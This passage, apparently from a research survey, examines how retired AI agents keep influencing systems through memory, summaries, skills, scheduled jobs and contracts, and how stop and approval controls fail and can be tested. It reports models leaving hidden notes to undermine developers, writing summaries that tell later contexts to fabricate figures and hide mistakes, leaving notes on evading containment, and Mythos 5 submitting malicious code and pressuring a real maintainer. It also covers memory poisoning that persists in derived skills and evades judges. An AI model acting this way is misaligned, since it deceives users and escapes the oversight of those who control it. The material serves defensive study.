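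Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, describes one case. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test an early version for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the model had left hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions, though Apollo thought the attempts would probably not have worked. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and this version was unusually willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic did not have results from the same tests on the final model. The case shows that a model can write such notes under pressure, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

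*OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes more direct evidence, which OpenAI published in September 2026. During training, an unreleased model wrote 27 compaction summaries containing instructions that resembled jailbreaks, which are texts meant to override a model's rules. In one, the model was reviewing scientific literature and added a rule that the answer must be under 30 words, with no tools and no citations. After the context reset, the model followed the rule and returned a 23-word refusal. In two other examples, the instructions had no visible effect.

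This looks more like a malfunction than a plan. When OpenAI had the model regenerate the full summaries, the behaviour never recurred. The company suspects the model had trouble ending its summaries but has not established the cause. The case meets the definition of retained influence whatever the cause, because the added rule changed what the model did in the next context.

In a second disclosure, OpenAI reported that while training GPT-5.6 Sol it found summaries that encouraged the next context to hide mistakes. One agent could not find historical figures for a financial model, so it proposed in its summary to make up reasonable ones and tell the user only if asked. According to OpenAI, later contexts often followed such instructions. The company flagged the behaviour in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's training summaries and 0.27% of those from a later model, GPT-6 Astra.

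This is the strongest evidence of the group because it includes both a rate and an effect on later behaviour. But it comes from training rather than deployment, and the "successor" was the same model continuing the same task. Popular AI suggests that a model could pass on an instruction to hide a failure without any loyalty between instances, because if hiding the failure earns a higher reward, so does passing on the instruction.

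Other reports are harder to interpret. In August 2026, the press reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes on escaping the company's internal constraints, apparently for future versions of itself. The forum post *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* points out that "future versions" could mean the same agent later in its run. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* mentions a study in which a deliberately misaligned model used external memory to evade oversight and an audit missed it. None of these cases is known to involve a retired agent whose notes later influenced a different agent in ordinary use.

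### Why deleting the entry may not be enough

If someone finds and deletes the Northgate entry, agent C may still have a skill called "fast reordering" that skips the approval step. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills can outlast the records they came from. They gave agents poisoned records of past work, let the software derive skills from them, and then deleted the records. The agent chose a policy-breaking skill in 10 of 25 tasks before the deletion and in 8 afterwards.

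Ying and colleagues summarise this as 80% persistence. The true figure could be higher, because the deletion left the skills untouched and a difference of two tasks may be due to chance. They tested one model and judged it by the skills it selected, without carrying out any real action.

Derived skills were also harder to recognise. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills that one of the systems derived from them. In a smaller sample, the judge flagged 37% of the skills when it saw only their content and 10% when it also saw their harmless-sounding names and descriptions. An auditor should therefore read a skill's content before its name and description.

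An agent can also copy an instruction stored in memory by obeying it, because the record it saves of the session may contain the instruction again. In MemoryDojo, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that returned a planted instruction included at least one such later copy, depending on the memory system. When the researchers refined the instruction's wording, the range rose to 37% to 63%. Deleting only the original entries at the end of those runs would have left the copies in place.

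Waiting for new material to displace an old entry is unreliable. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, a planted instruction no longer affected any later task on a system called Letta. On another system, Memora, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

Some storage keeps old versions by design. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The posts may not have been meant for later agents, but an agent with access to the edit history could also read them.

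The survey proposes tracking lineage, the chain from a source to everything that agents derived from it. An operator who finds a bad entry should first take it out of use and record its lineage, because deleting it immediately could destroy the evidence needed to find what was derived from it. The operator then searches summaries, indexes, skills, workflow rules, permissions, cached plans and shared files. After the repair, the operator checks whether the original problem can recur and reports which stores were inaccessible.

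Such a rollback covers only the descendants that someone has found. Others may be missed because summarising can leave nothing in the new text that points back to its source. The survey, which drew on 683 papers, found little evidence that anyone has tested repairs of this kind. The company could instead restore the whole memory store to a copy from before agent B started work. That would remove derived entries that nobody had identified, but it would also delete everything useful added since, and it would not remove a skill that agent C had already copied to another server.

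## Scheduled jobs, delegated tasks and commitments that outlive the agent

The Northgate entry has no effect until another agent reads it, but agent B's scheduled job will place its order on day 90 even if the company no longer uses any AI. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a halted AI system leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them.

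### What sets each carrier off

Most of these carriers are ordinary parts of business software. A queue holds messages until a program is ready to process them. A retry is another attempt after a failure. If the supplier's website was down when agent B tried to order, a program might send the same order again an hour later. The paper would then arrive even though agent B's log correctly recorded a failed order.

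A prepared payment is one that somebody has entered but the bank has not yet sent. A standing order repeats a payment on fixed dates. A self-executing contract, often called a smart contract, is a program that holds money and pays it out when its code detects that a condition has been met.

| Carrier | What fires it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Timer or scheduled job | A date or time | The administrator of the server that holds it |
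| Queued message | A program collects it from the queue | The queue's operator, until a program collects it |
| Webhook | An event in another service | The administrator of either service |
| Retry | The end of a waiting period after a failure | The operator of the program that retries |
| Subagent or delegated task | Often nothing, as it is already running | Whoever runs it, possibly another company |
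| Prepared payment | A release date or a final approval | The account holder or the bank, until the bank sends it |
| Standing order | The next payment date | The account holder or the bank |
| Self-executing contract | A condition that its code can check | Anyone to whom the code gives that power, possibly nobody |

Many of these chances to stop a carrier last only a limited time. If an operator halts agent B but leaves the queue's programs running, the programs may carry out everything in the queue within an hour.

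Perez observes that an agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it and the companies that run its infrastructure can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. In agent B's case, the company can delete a job from its own server but needs the supplier's help to remove an order from the supplier's queue.

Perez used two language models from different companies to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 retained incidents, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly the technical means for agentic systems and the legal authority for informational and economic harms. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stopping fails, because a database of harms leaves out those that somebody prevented. Perez also surveyed 40 AI laws and policies and found binding requirements about stopping in only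 seven.

### Tasks passed to other agents

Suppose agent B delegated its price checks to a subagent, which passed some of the work to a translation agent at another firm. Agent B also delegated deliveries to a shipping agent that the sales department uses. When the company withdraws agent B's authority, it has to decide which of these agents should stop.

*VERA* (2026), a design for withdrawing authority from connected agents, treats the delegations as a network G. If e is the delegation that the company withdraws, the agents to stop are

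reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that have authority through some chain of delegations, and the backslash means "leaving out". The formula therefore selects the agents that would have no authority once e is gone. These are agent B, the price checker and the translator, which should be stopped. The shipping agent can continue because it still has authority from the sales department. Simpler rules can stop too many agents or too few. Stopping everything below agent B would disrupt the sales department's deliveries, while stopping only the company's own agents would leave the translator running.

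The formula assumes that one remaining source of authority is enough, which would be wrong if an agent needed permission from two departments. It also selects agents rather than tasks, so the shipping agent could still be working on a delivery that agent B requested. Zhu and Wang's rule that continuing work must be reattached to a valid grant would cover that delivery.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes that when an agent terminates, the software managing it should cancel the agent's unfinished tool calls and close its sessions. If a call can't be cancelled, the software should record a compensating action, such as returning purchased goods, so that the call's effects don't go unmanaged.

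### What operators expect a stop to do

Agents usually run inside a framework, which is software that passes a model's requests to tools and provides controls for approving actions, cancelling runs and setting time limits. Khan argues that the names and documentation of these controls lead operators to expect four things:

1. While a run is waiting for approval, none of its actions that need approval takes effect.
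2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. Each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
4. Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing further from that run takes effect.

No framework formally promises all of this, so Khan describes the failures as a mismatch between what operators expect and what the software does.

Khan tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that contained no language model. Each program wrote a log entry in place of a real action, so the log recorded exactly when and how many times the action would have taken effect.

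| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action after resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the action |
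| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Actions can take effect during an approval pause because frameworks can run several branches of a task at once, and an approval request pauses only its own branch. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 parallel actions in the same step as the request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval. An operator can't prevent this by rejecting the request faster, because the action finishes before anyone can respond to the request.

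Some frameworks avoid some of the failures. Three save completed work and so don't repeat it, and OpenAI's does not allow a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt. Khan also tested Temporal, a platform that records every finished step of a long process. It did not repeat actions after a restart, but a task that never checked in with the platform could still act after being cancelled, a risk noted in Temporal's documentation.

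### One cancelled run, second by second

A run can produce an accurate "cancelled" message and still place an order later. Suppose agent B uses an ordering tool that runs on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program. The times below are invented, but the sequence matches Khan's cancellation test.

| Time | Main program | Worker thread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Starts the ordering tool and waits for its result | Requests a price from the supplier |
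| 2 seconds | An operator cancels the run, and the program stops waiting and displays "cancelled" | Is still waiting for the price |
| 5 seconds | Does nothing more for this run | Receives the price and sends the order |
| 6 seconds | Still displays "cancelled" | Receives the supplier's confirmation, which nothing reads |

The message correctly describes the main program, which did abandon the run at 2 seconds. But cancelling the run only made the main program stop waiting for the worker thread. It did not interrupt the thread. If the main program keeps the only log, that log will show a cancelled run and no order, so the company would have to check with the supplier to find out whether an order was placed.

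Whether a tool completes its action after cancellation depends on details that an operator rarely sees. Python tools that ran without a separate thread stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them, but in LangGraph.js even tools without a separate thread completed their actions. The damage is usually limited to the one action already under way. Waiting a few minutes before declaring the run finished would often catch such a failure, but it would not catch a job set for day 90.

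### How often approvals leak

To see how often real models trigger the approval failure, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph and ran each on three tasks, 100 times per task. Whenever a model requested the consequential action together with another tool call, the test ran that action on one branch while an approval request waited on a parallel one. The action took effect before anyone had decided in 215 of the 1,200 runs:

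- GPT-4o: 133 of 300
- Llama 3.3 70B: 56 of 300
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 26 of 300
- DeepSeek's chat model: 0 of 300

Every parallel request led to a leak, so the differences between models reflect how often each one made them. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

Khan chose the three tasks because they tend to produce parallel requests, so the 215 leaks do not give a rate for everyday use. On an independent set of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 batches of tool calls that included an action needing approval, and none of those batches also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did combine two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 batches. When Khan gave it jobs with two independent actions, such as publishing software and notifying people, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. The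 risk therefore depends heavily on the task, and none of these figures measures how often actions follow a cancellation in live use.

Khan also found 13 public reports of such failures from users of three frameworks. Five concerned parallel approvals, six repeated work and two cancellation. In one cancellation report, a LlamaIndex process ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. None of the five approval reports describes an action taking effect while a person was deciding, although an operator might never notice if one did. The reports show that these problems occur outside the laboratory, but not how often.

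### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before a tool performs it. Every request carries one label for the run and another for the action. SoundGate refuses a request if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if it has already released the same action. It holds any other action that needs approval until someone decides, and releases the rest. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate, no action took effect early.

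In the cancelled run above, the worker thread would have submitted its order to the gate at 5 seconds. The gate would have refused it because the operator had cancelled the run at 2 seconds. But if the gate had already released the order at 1 second, the gate could not have recalled it.

The protection depends on complete mediation, which means that every effect must pass through the gate. A single tool that someone forgot to connect can bypass it. Operators can guard against this by having the operating system block the tools' access to every network address except the gate's. A forgotten tool then returns an error instead of placing an order. Tools that act by changing shared files or sending messages to other local programs need further restrictions.

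The gate adds little delay. The median time for a request and its answer was 53 microseconds, and in 20 customer-service episodes the gate added about 1 millisecond to each action that changed data. When it saved its decisions to disk so that they would survive a crash, it handled about 12,000 requests a second from 128 clients. Connecting a Python framework takes 22 lines of code, but finding every tool that can act is more work. Actions also must wait whenever the gate is down.

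The gate might not stop agent B's day-90 order. Creating the scheduled job is an action, and once the gate has released that action, the job sits on the server. The gate can refuse the order only if the job has to submit it to the gate under the label of agent B's cancelled run. If the server sends the order straight to the supplier, cancelling agent B's run does not stop it.

### Contracts the agent has already made

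Suppose agent B agreed to buy a year's supply of paper from Northgate while it had authority to do so. The contract is between the company and Northgate, so it remains in force after agent B's authority ends. The company is also unlikely to escape the contract by blaming the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost.

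An order that agent B places after its retirement may still bind the company. The law distinguishes actual authority, the permission the company gave, from apparent authority, what others can reasonably infer from the company's conduct. Blycha and colleagues explain that revocation ends actual authority, but the company remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a person's insanity ended their agent's actual authority, but that person remained liable to a trader who had not been told of it. The same reasoning could bind the company to the order that went out three seconds after the cancellation.

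In a problem from *LEGO* (2026), a study of legal reasoning by language models, a company dismisses a salesperson and announces it in an internal email, but does not recover the salesperson's blank contracts, which bear the company's seal. The salesperson uses one to sign a deal the next day. The reference answer is that the deal can bind the company under Article 172 of China's Civil Code, because a sealed contract gives the other party reason to believe that the salesperson has authority. According to *LEGO*, the answer could change if the other party had received notice of the dismissal. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the sealed contract might be an account that the company left open on a supplier's ordering site.

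Notifying everyone is harder when an agent deals with thousands of counterparties at machine speed. Blycha and colleagues propose a register of AI agents, together with software that checks an agent's authority before each transaction. A contract could then state that a revocation counts as notice as soon as it is recorded. The system would also record when the agent's authority ended and when its activity stopped, so everyone could see the gap between the two. The proposal still needs testing in practice, and the notice rule would cover people who have not signed such a contract only if legislation said so.

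### Promises that wait for a condition

Suppose agent B also promised that the company would pay Northgate £5,000 in any year in which it bought fewer than 1,000 boxes. Write K = 1 if agent B made this promise, E = 1 if purchases fall short and Y = 1 if the company owes the payment. Then

Y = E · K.

This has the same form as the equation for the day-90 job, so a year with enough purchases looks the same whether or not the promise exists. Agent B always ordered more than 1,000 boxes. Replacing it with agent C triggers the payment if agent C prefers another supplier.

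Waiting for a claim rules out such a promise only slowly. If the condition has a 5% chance of occurring each year, ten years without a claim lower the estimated probability that the promise exists from 2% to only about 1.2%.

A promise is easier to find than a hidden job in one respect, because the other party usually has a record of it. The company can ask each supplier to list its outstanding agreements, as auditors ask banks and customers to confirm balances. Northgate has good reason to report a promise in its favour. But asking suppliers works only if the company knows everyone agent B dealt with, and a dishonest supplier might claim a promise that agent B never made.

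### When a commitment ought to survive

Cancelling all of an agent's commitments when the agent is retired would be unfair to people who relied on them. Northgate, for example, may have bought stock for the company and turned away other customers. A company could also escape any bad contract by retiring the agent that made it, so suppliers would soon demand payment in advance or refuse to deal with AI agents at all.

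Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause harm. Perez compares AI agents with chemical plants, where cutting the power may cause the release that the operator wanted to prevent. When an American court halts dangerous work, federal law allows for the shutdown to happen "in a safe and orderly manner". Blycha and colleagues suggest narrowing an agent's authority instead of revoking it when a complete stop would cause heavy losses. Agent B might, for instance, be allowed to complete existing orders but not to place new ones, though it would continue to affect the world in the meantime.

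Protecting commitments also makes abuse possible. An agent that expects to be retired could sign long contracts because they will outlast it, or someone could manipulate the agent into doing so. An innocent supplier could still claim to have acted in good faith, unlike one who was part of the scheme. The company therefore has to set limits before the agent starts work, for example by capping the length and value of its contracts or requiring every supplier to accept a clause that lets the company cancel when the agent retires.

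Having a manager review the surviving contracts does not fully resolve the conflict. Suppose the company owes Northgate £8,000 for paper it no longer wants, and breaking the contract would cost £10,000. A manager who thinks independently will probably pay the £8,000, but would have bought nothing if agent B had never signed. Paying the £10,000 would also result from the signature. Unless Northgate agrees to release the company, agent B's influence lasts until the contract ends. An accurate retirement record would list the contract, the amount due, the end date and the manager now responsible for it.

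## Testing for retained influence by intervening

A retirement record can list only the jobs and contracts that somebody has found, and some of those may have no effect. To learn more, the company can turn the definition of retained influence into an experiment by simulating future events in copies of its systems, once with what agent B left behind and once without it.

### The paired-run test

1. On day 0, make two copies of everything within a stated boundary, such as the purchasing server, the memory store and agent C's model. Disconnect both from the outside world.
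2. Connect each copy to stand-ins for the suppliers and the bank, which answer requests and record them but do nothing else.
3. Remove or disable the suspected carrier in one copy.
4. Set the same conditions in both copies, including the clock, the incoming messages and, where possible, the random numbers.
5. Run both copies past the date or event that might be the trigger.
6. Compare the orders and payments that the stand-ins recorded.

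To test the scheduled job, the evaluator deletes it from one of two copies and sets both clocks to day 90. Only the untouched copy sends an order. Since nothing else differed, the job caused the order.

The comparison can't reveal anything that both copies share. If the evaluator suspects the Northgate memory entry and deletes only that, both copies still contain the job, and both send an order that nobody authorised. The test correctly rules out the entry as the cause, but it doesn't expose the shared problem. The evaluator therefore has to read the orders as well as compare them.

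Moving the clock forward can also cause a test to miss a job. Some schedulers skip any job whose time the clock has jumped over, so it is safer to set the clock to just before each date and let it run normally past it. A job may also fail in the copy but succeed in reality if it needs a password that the company renews every month, since the copy's password may have expired by day 90. The evaluator can check for both problems by planting a harmless job with a known date in each copy. If the planted job doesn't run, the evaluator can't conclude anything from the absence of other orders.

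Testing is also harder when agents choose their words partly at random, because two identical copies may behave differently. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that judge whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer. It found that more than 80% of the instability in the tools' verdicts came from random variation between runs, not from the changes the researchers were testing. An evaluator should therefore first run two unmodified copies and measure how much their behavior differs.

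If the random numbers can't be fixed, the evaluator has to compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the carrier. Suppose agent C places an unauthorised order in 5% of runs without a certain carrier and in 15% with it. About 140 runs of each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the job always fires, one pair of runs is enough.

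### What to change

The evaluator applies an intervention to both copies if it creates the conditions under which a carrier might act, but to only one copy if it changes the suspected carrier.

| Intervention | Copies changed | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the clock | Both | Something acts on a date | A program that counts its own steps, or that also needs an event |
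| Supply a rare event | Both | Something acts on that event | Events that nobody thought of |
| Remove one carrier | One | The outcome depends on that carrier | A carrier that has a backup |
| Replace past output with a neutral substitute | One | The content of a report or memory changes a later decision | Influence that survives in the substitute |
| Replay an incident with one fact changed | One | That fact changed the outcome | Anything the replay fails to reproduce |

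Good rare events to test first are those that happen when an agent is retired: someone closes its account, its regular status messages stop, and a successor logs in. Disabling Davis Lu's account in a copy of his employer's network would have locked out the copy's users without interrupting work on the real network.

Replacing an input with a neutral substitute usually gives a clearer result than deleting it. Suppose agent B's handover report contains stock figures and recommends Northgate for all paper. If the evaluator deletes the report, agent C loses the figures as well as the recommendation, and may behave oddly because a file is missing. The evaluator can instead swap in a report with the same figures, length and layout but no recommendation. If agent C then orders from another supplier, the recommendation made the difference. Writing the substitute takes some judgement, though, because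 agent B may have chosen the figures to favour Northgate.

These tests treat a model as one part of a larger system. An evaluator can also intervene inside the model by fine-tuning it or adding noise to its weights.

### Carriers that back each other up

Let L₁ and L₂ equal 1 when two jobs are present and 0 when they are absent. If either job is enough to place the order,

Y = 1 − (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂).

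As with agent B's main job and its backup, testing the jobs one at a time clears both of them.

With ten suspected carriers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of carriers to leave in place. At a minute per run, testing them all takes about 17 hours, which is feasible. With thirty carriers, testing every combination would take about 2,000 years.

Grouped removal is much faster. The evaluator first removes all ten items on the list. If the order still goes out, something that isn't on the list is placing it. If the order stops, the evaluator puts all ten back and removes them one by one, restoring an item if its removal stops the order and otherwise leaving it out.

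Suppose jobs 1 and 2 can place the order together, and so can jobs 3 and 4. The evaluator removes job 1 and the order is still placed, because jobs 3 and 4 are still there, so job 1 stays out. Job 2 stays out for the same reason. Removing job 3 now stops the order, and so does removing job 4, so the evaluator puts each of them back. The other six make no difference. After ten runs, the evaluator has found that jobs 3 and 4 are enough to place the order. The evaluator then removes those two, restores the rest and repeats the search, which finds jobs 1 and 2. A last run without any of the four produces no order. The whole search takes 22 runs, including the checks at the start and between rounds.

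This shortcut assumes that adding a carrier never prevents the order. One of the ten might be a rule that agent B wrote to block duplicate orders, and removing it with the rest could cause an order that would not otherwise happen. Another might be a job that acts only when the others disappear. If carriers can interact in any way, ruling out every combination requires all 1,024 runs.

Removing a large group can also break the system. If the ten items include a file that the purchasing program needs, the program will crash, no orders will go out, and the test will appear to have worked. The evaluator should confirm that ordinary orders still work after each removal. The same mistake on the live server would stop the company's purchasing, so the evaluator should try the grouped removal on a copy first.

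### How many independent changes a test needs

Carriers often influence a decision by degrees. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, work out how many changes an evaluator must make to learn which inputs a system uses. Their theorem covers systems whose output is a product of powers of the inputs. In the purchasing case, agent C's order quantity q might depend on a sales forecast f and on an estimate m that agent B left in memory:

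q = κ · f^θ₁ · m^θ₂.

Here κ is a constant. If θ₂ = 0, agent C ignores agent B's estimate. Multiplying f by a and m by b multiplies the order by some ratio r, where

log r = θ₁ log a + θ₂ log b.

If an evaluator doubles both numbers and the order doubles, then θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. Agent C may still be using only the forecast, only the estimate, or both. Quadrupling both numbers gives the same equation. Doubling only the forecast gives a new equation, and the two equations together determine both exponents.

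In general, the evaluator writes the logarithms of each change as a row of a matrix U. The tests identify how the system uses all n inputs exactly when U has rank n, meaning that it has n linearly independent rows. With fewer independent rows, the tests can't distinguish some systems from each other, and making an existing change larger doesn't help. A narrower question may need fewer changes. For example, changing only agent B's estimate is enough to show whether agent C uses it, even if the evaluator learns nothing about the forecast.

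Khanbayov and colleagues applied this to AI models that estimate a droplet's speed from a video that includes a ruler. They relabelled the ruler, resized the whole picture and misstated the frame rate. Relabelling alone can't distinguish a model that follows the droplet but ignores the ruler from one that always gives the same speed. They also calculated the score a model could get without reading the ruler. With three equally common ruler settings, the best fixed guess is correct a third of the time, so a score has to be well above a third to show that the model read the ruler.

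The tests could not distinguish any of the three models from the same model instructed to ignore the video. For the one model that received all three kinds of change, two relabellings implied exponents with opposite signs. No single exponent fits both, so the theorem didn't apply to that model.

The restriction to products of powers matters for hidden carriers. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that these are the only systems in which a change always has the same proportional effect, whatever the values of the other inputs. With backup jobs, the effect depends on the other inputs, since removing job 1 has no effect while job 2 is present and a complete effect when job 2 is absent. Ten independent changes can therefore be enough for ten inputs that vary continuously in a product of powers, while ten jobs that either run or don't may need 1,024 tests, one for each combination.

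### What a limited set of interventions can certify

Evaluators can rarely intervene on every part of a system. Mohammad and colleagues prove that if two mechanisms respond identically to every intervention an evaluator may use, any verdict based on those responses must be the same for both. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it is easy to forget. For example, if the company may only move the clock, it can't distinguish a system with a job that fires when someone closes agent B's account from a system without that job. Repeating the clock test won't help, so the evaluator needs to use a different kind of intervention or look inside the system.

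An evaluator can still certify the narrower claim that all explanations not yet ruled out agree about every intervention within some limit. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this. The evaluator lists the candidate explanations that fit the record, picks an intervention for which at least two of them predict different results, tries it on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. The evaluator repeats this until no intervention within the chosen limit can distinguish the remaining candidates. The limit restricts how far an intervention can depart from what actually happened.

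Four candidates for agent B show what the resulting certificate means. Each change costs 1, so making both costs 2.

| Candidate | Clock moved to day 90 | Account closed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job | No order | No order | No order |
| Job fires on day 90 | Order | No order | Order |
| Job fires when the account closes | No order | Order | Order |
| Job fires on day 90 if the account is closed | No order | No order | Order |

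Suppose the last candidate is true and the evaluator can make only one change at a time. Moving the clock produces no order, which eliminates the second candidate, and closing the account produces no order, which eliminates the third. The two remaining candidates predict the same result for any one change, so the procedure stops and certifies that nothing will happen after any one change. The certificate is correct, but it won't help a company that is about to close the account and will later reach day 90. With a limit of two changes, the evaluator would make both together and find the job.

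Observation alone can't provide even the narrower certificate. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if someone predicts the results of interventions from the record alone, their worst-case error rate is at least half the rate at which the two most different candidates disagree. Some pairs of the candidates above disagree on two of the three interventions, so the worst-case error rate is at least one third, however long the record is.

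Finding the right intervention can also be hard. Deciding whether any intervention within a resource limit distinguishes two candidates is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is hard when an intervention may change many variables at once. If it may change only two or three, the evaluator can check every possible intervention.

Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three-digit numbers in which the colour of the ink matched the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, though, the classifiers' answers differed from those based on shape 26% of the time, because they had never needed to separate shape from colour. Certifying what a classifier was responding to took an average of 13.6 edits per picture.

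All of these certificates depend on the truth being among the original candidates. If every candidate is eliminated, the evaluator knows that the list was wrong, but some candidates can survive even when it is wrong. In one version of the experiment, some networks bypassed an internal step that every candidate relied on, and certificates about that step could be void with no sign of it. Twenty extra random interventions refuted 69% of these certificates. The company would face the same problem if every candidate included orders passing through the approval service, but agent B had found another route. Random spot checks are worth doing, but passing them doesn't prove that the list was complete.

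### Volkswagen's cars on the road

Engineers found the first evidence of Volkswagen's emissions software by testing cars on the road instead of in a laboratory. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in the United States, to find out for European governments whether such cars could be clean in everyday driving.

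In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them through cities, along highways and over hills. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. On rollers in a laboratory, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, well below the limit of about 0.043.

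The researchers tested the same cars in both settings, so differences between cars could not explain the result. They had also checked for fault codes beforehand and found none. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less, so emissions should have been lower on the road. The third car stayed at or below the limit on every route except the hilly one, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

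The tests showed that the cars' emissions depended heavily on the setting, but they did not show why. A road differs from rollers in its gradients, traffic and changes of speed, and any of these might have affected the emissions. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars and did not name them. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two cars with high emissions as Volkswagens.

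The explanation came almost 16 months after the final report. A timeline from CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions research centre, dates the report to 15 May 2014 and the company's admission to 3 September 2015. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen disclosed a second engine calibration, intended to run only during certification tests, after regulators demanded an explanation. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected an emissions test and turned the full controls on only during the test.

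An evaluator who had agent B's server and saw a difference between two settings could change one condition at a time in a copy until the difference disappeared. This would go further than the road tests, in which the engineers could not rerun the same road without the hills.

### Replaying the July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, noticed unusual data transfers during a test of AI models' hacking skills. The institute had given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created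 fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

The institute wanted to know whether the model attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code, starting from a compaction summary of its earlier work. The summary called real people "personas", so the researchers first substituted neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access produced the results of its actions.

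Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, including all 25 with the full 16 clarifications. By the rule of three, its true rate of continuing in that condition is probably at least 88%. But when the researchers stopped to ask the model directly, after about four clarifications it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Interviewing the model would therefore have led them to predict its behavior wrongly.

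An explicit prohibition had much more effect than the facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still worrying for such a plain instruction, although developers would normally put such a rule in the model's main instructions rather than a summary.

The replays leave some questions about cause unanswered. Every run used the neutral wording, so the replays can't show how much the word "persona" contributed. The researchers also averaged over random selections of the clarifications, which measures the effect of adding more of them but not the effect of any single fact. Because each replay began with the attack already under way, the results provide little evidence about what led the model to plan it.

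In 2,250 replays across ten models, the models continued the attack 42% of the time. When they didn't continue, they typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place. The study's yes-or-no measure counts such a run as one without a continued attack, which suits the study's purpose. An evaluator of retained influence would have to count the earlier actions that were still in place.

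### What a copy leaves out

A copy of the institute's computers would also have missed part of what the agents left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in another run, a Mythos 5 agent published its own account credentials on the public internet so that other agents on the same test could use them. It later left written instructions there for how they should coordinate. A copy of the test machines, run forward, would have contained neither the credentials nor any later agent that might find them.

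The company can't copy Northgate's ordering system either. A stand-in replies the way its author expects Northgate to, so it may accept an order that the real system would reject, or fail to send the message that triggers a job. Some suppliers offer a test version of their system, which gives more realistic replies but won't contain an order already waiting in the real queue. A paired run can therefore support claims only about the company's own machines, and the evaluator has to ask Northgate about its system.

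Some tests are too dangerous to run on the live system. If someone at Fannie Mae had tested Rajendrasinh Makwana's script by moving the real network's clock forward, the script might have destroyed the data it was written to destroy. A badly isolated copy is also risky, because a copied job with a working password and a network connection will place a real order.

The company can't remove other carriers for the comparison. It can delete a contract from a copy of its files, but the real contract still binds it. Nobody can restore a manager to their state of mind before agent B's advice, so experiments on people have to compare groups.

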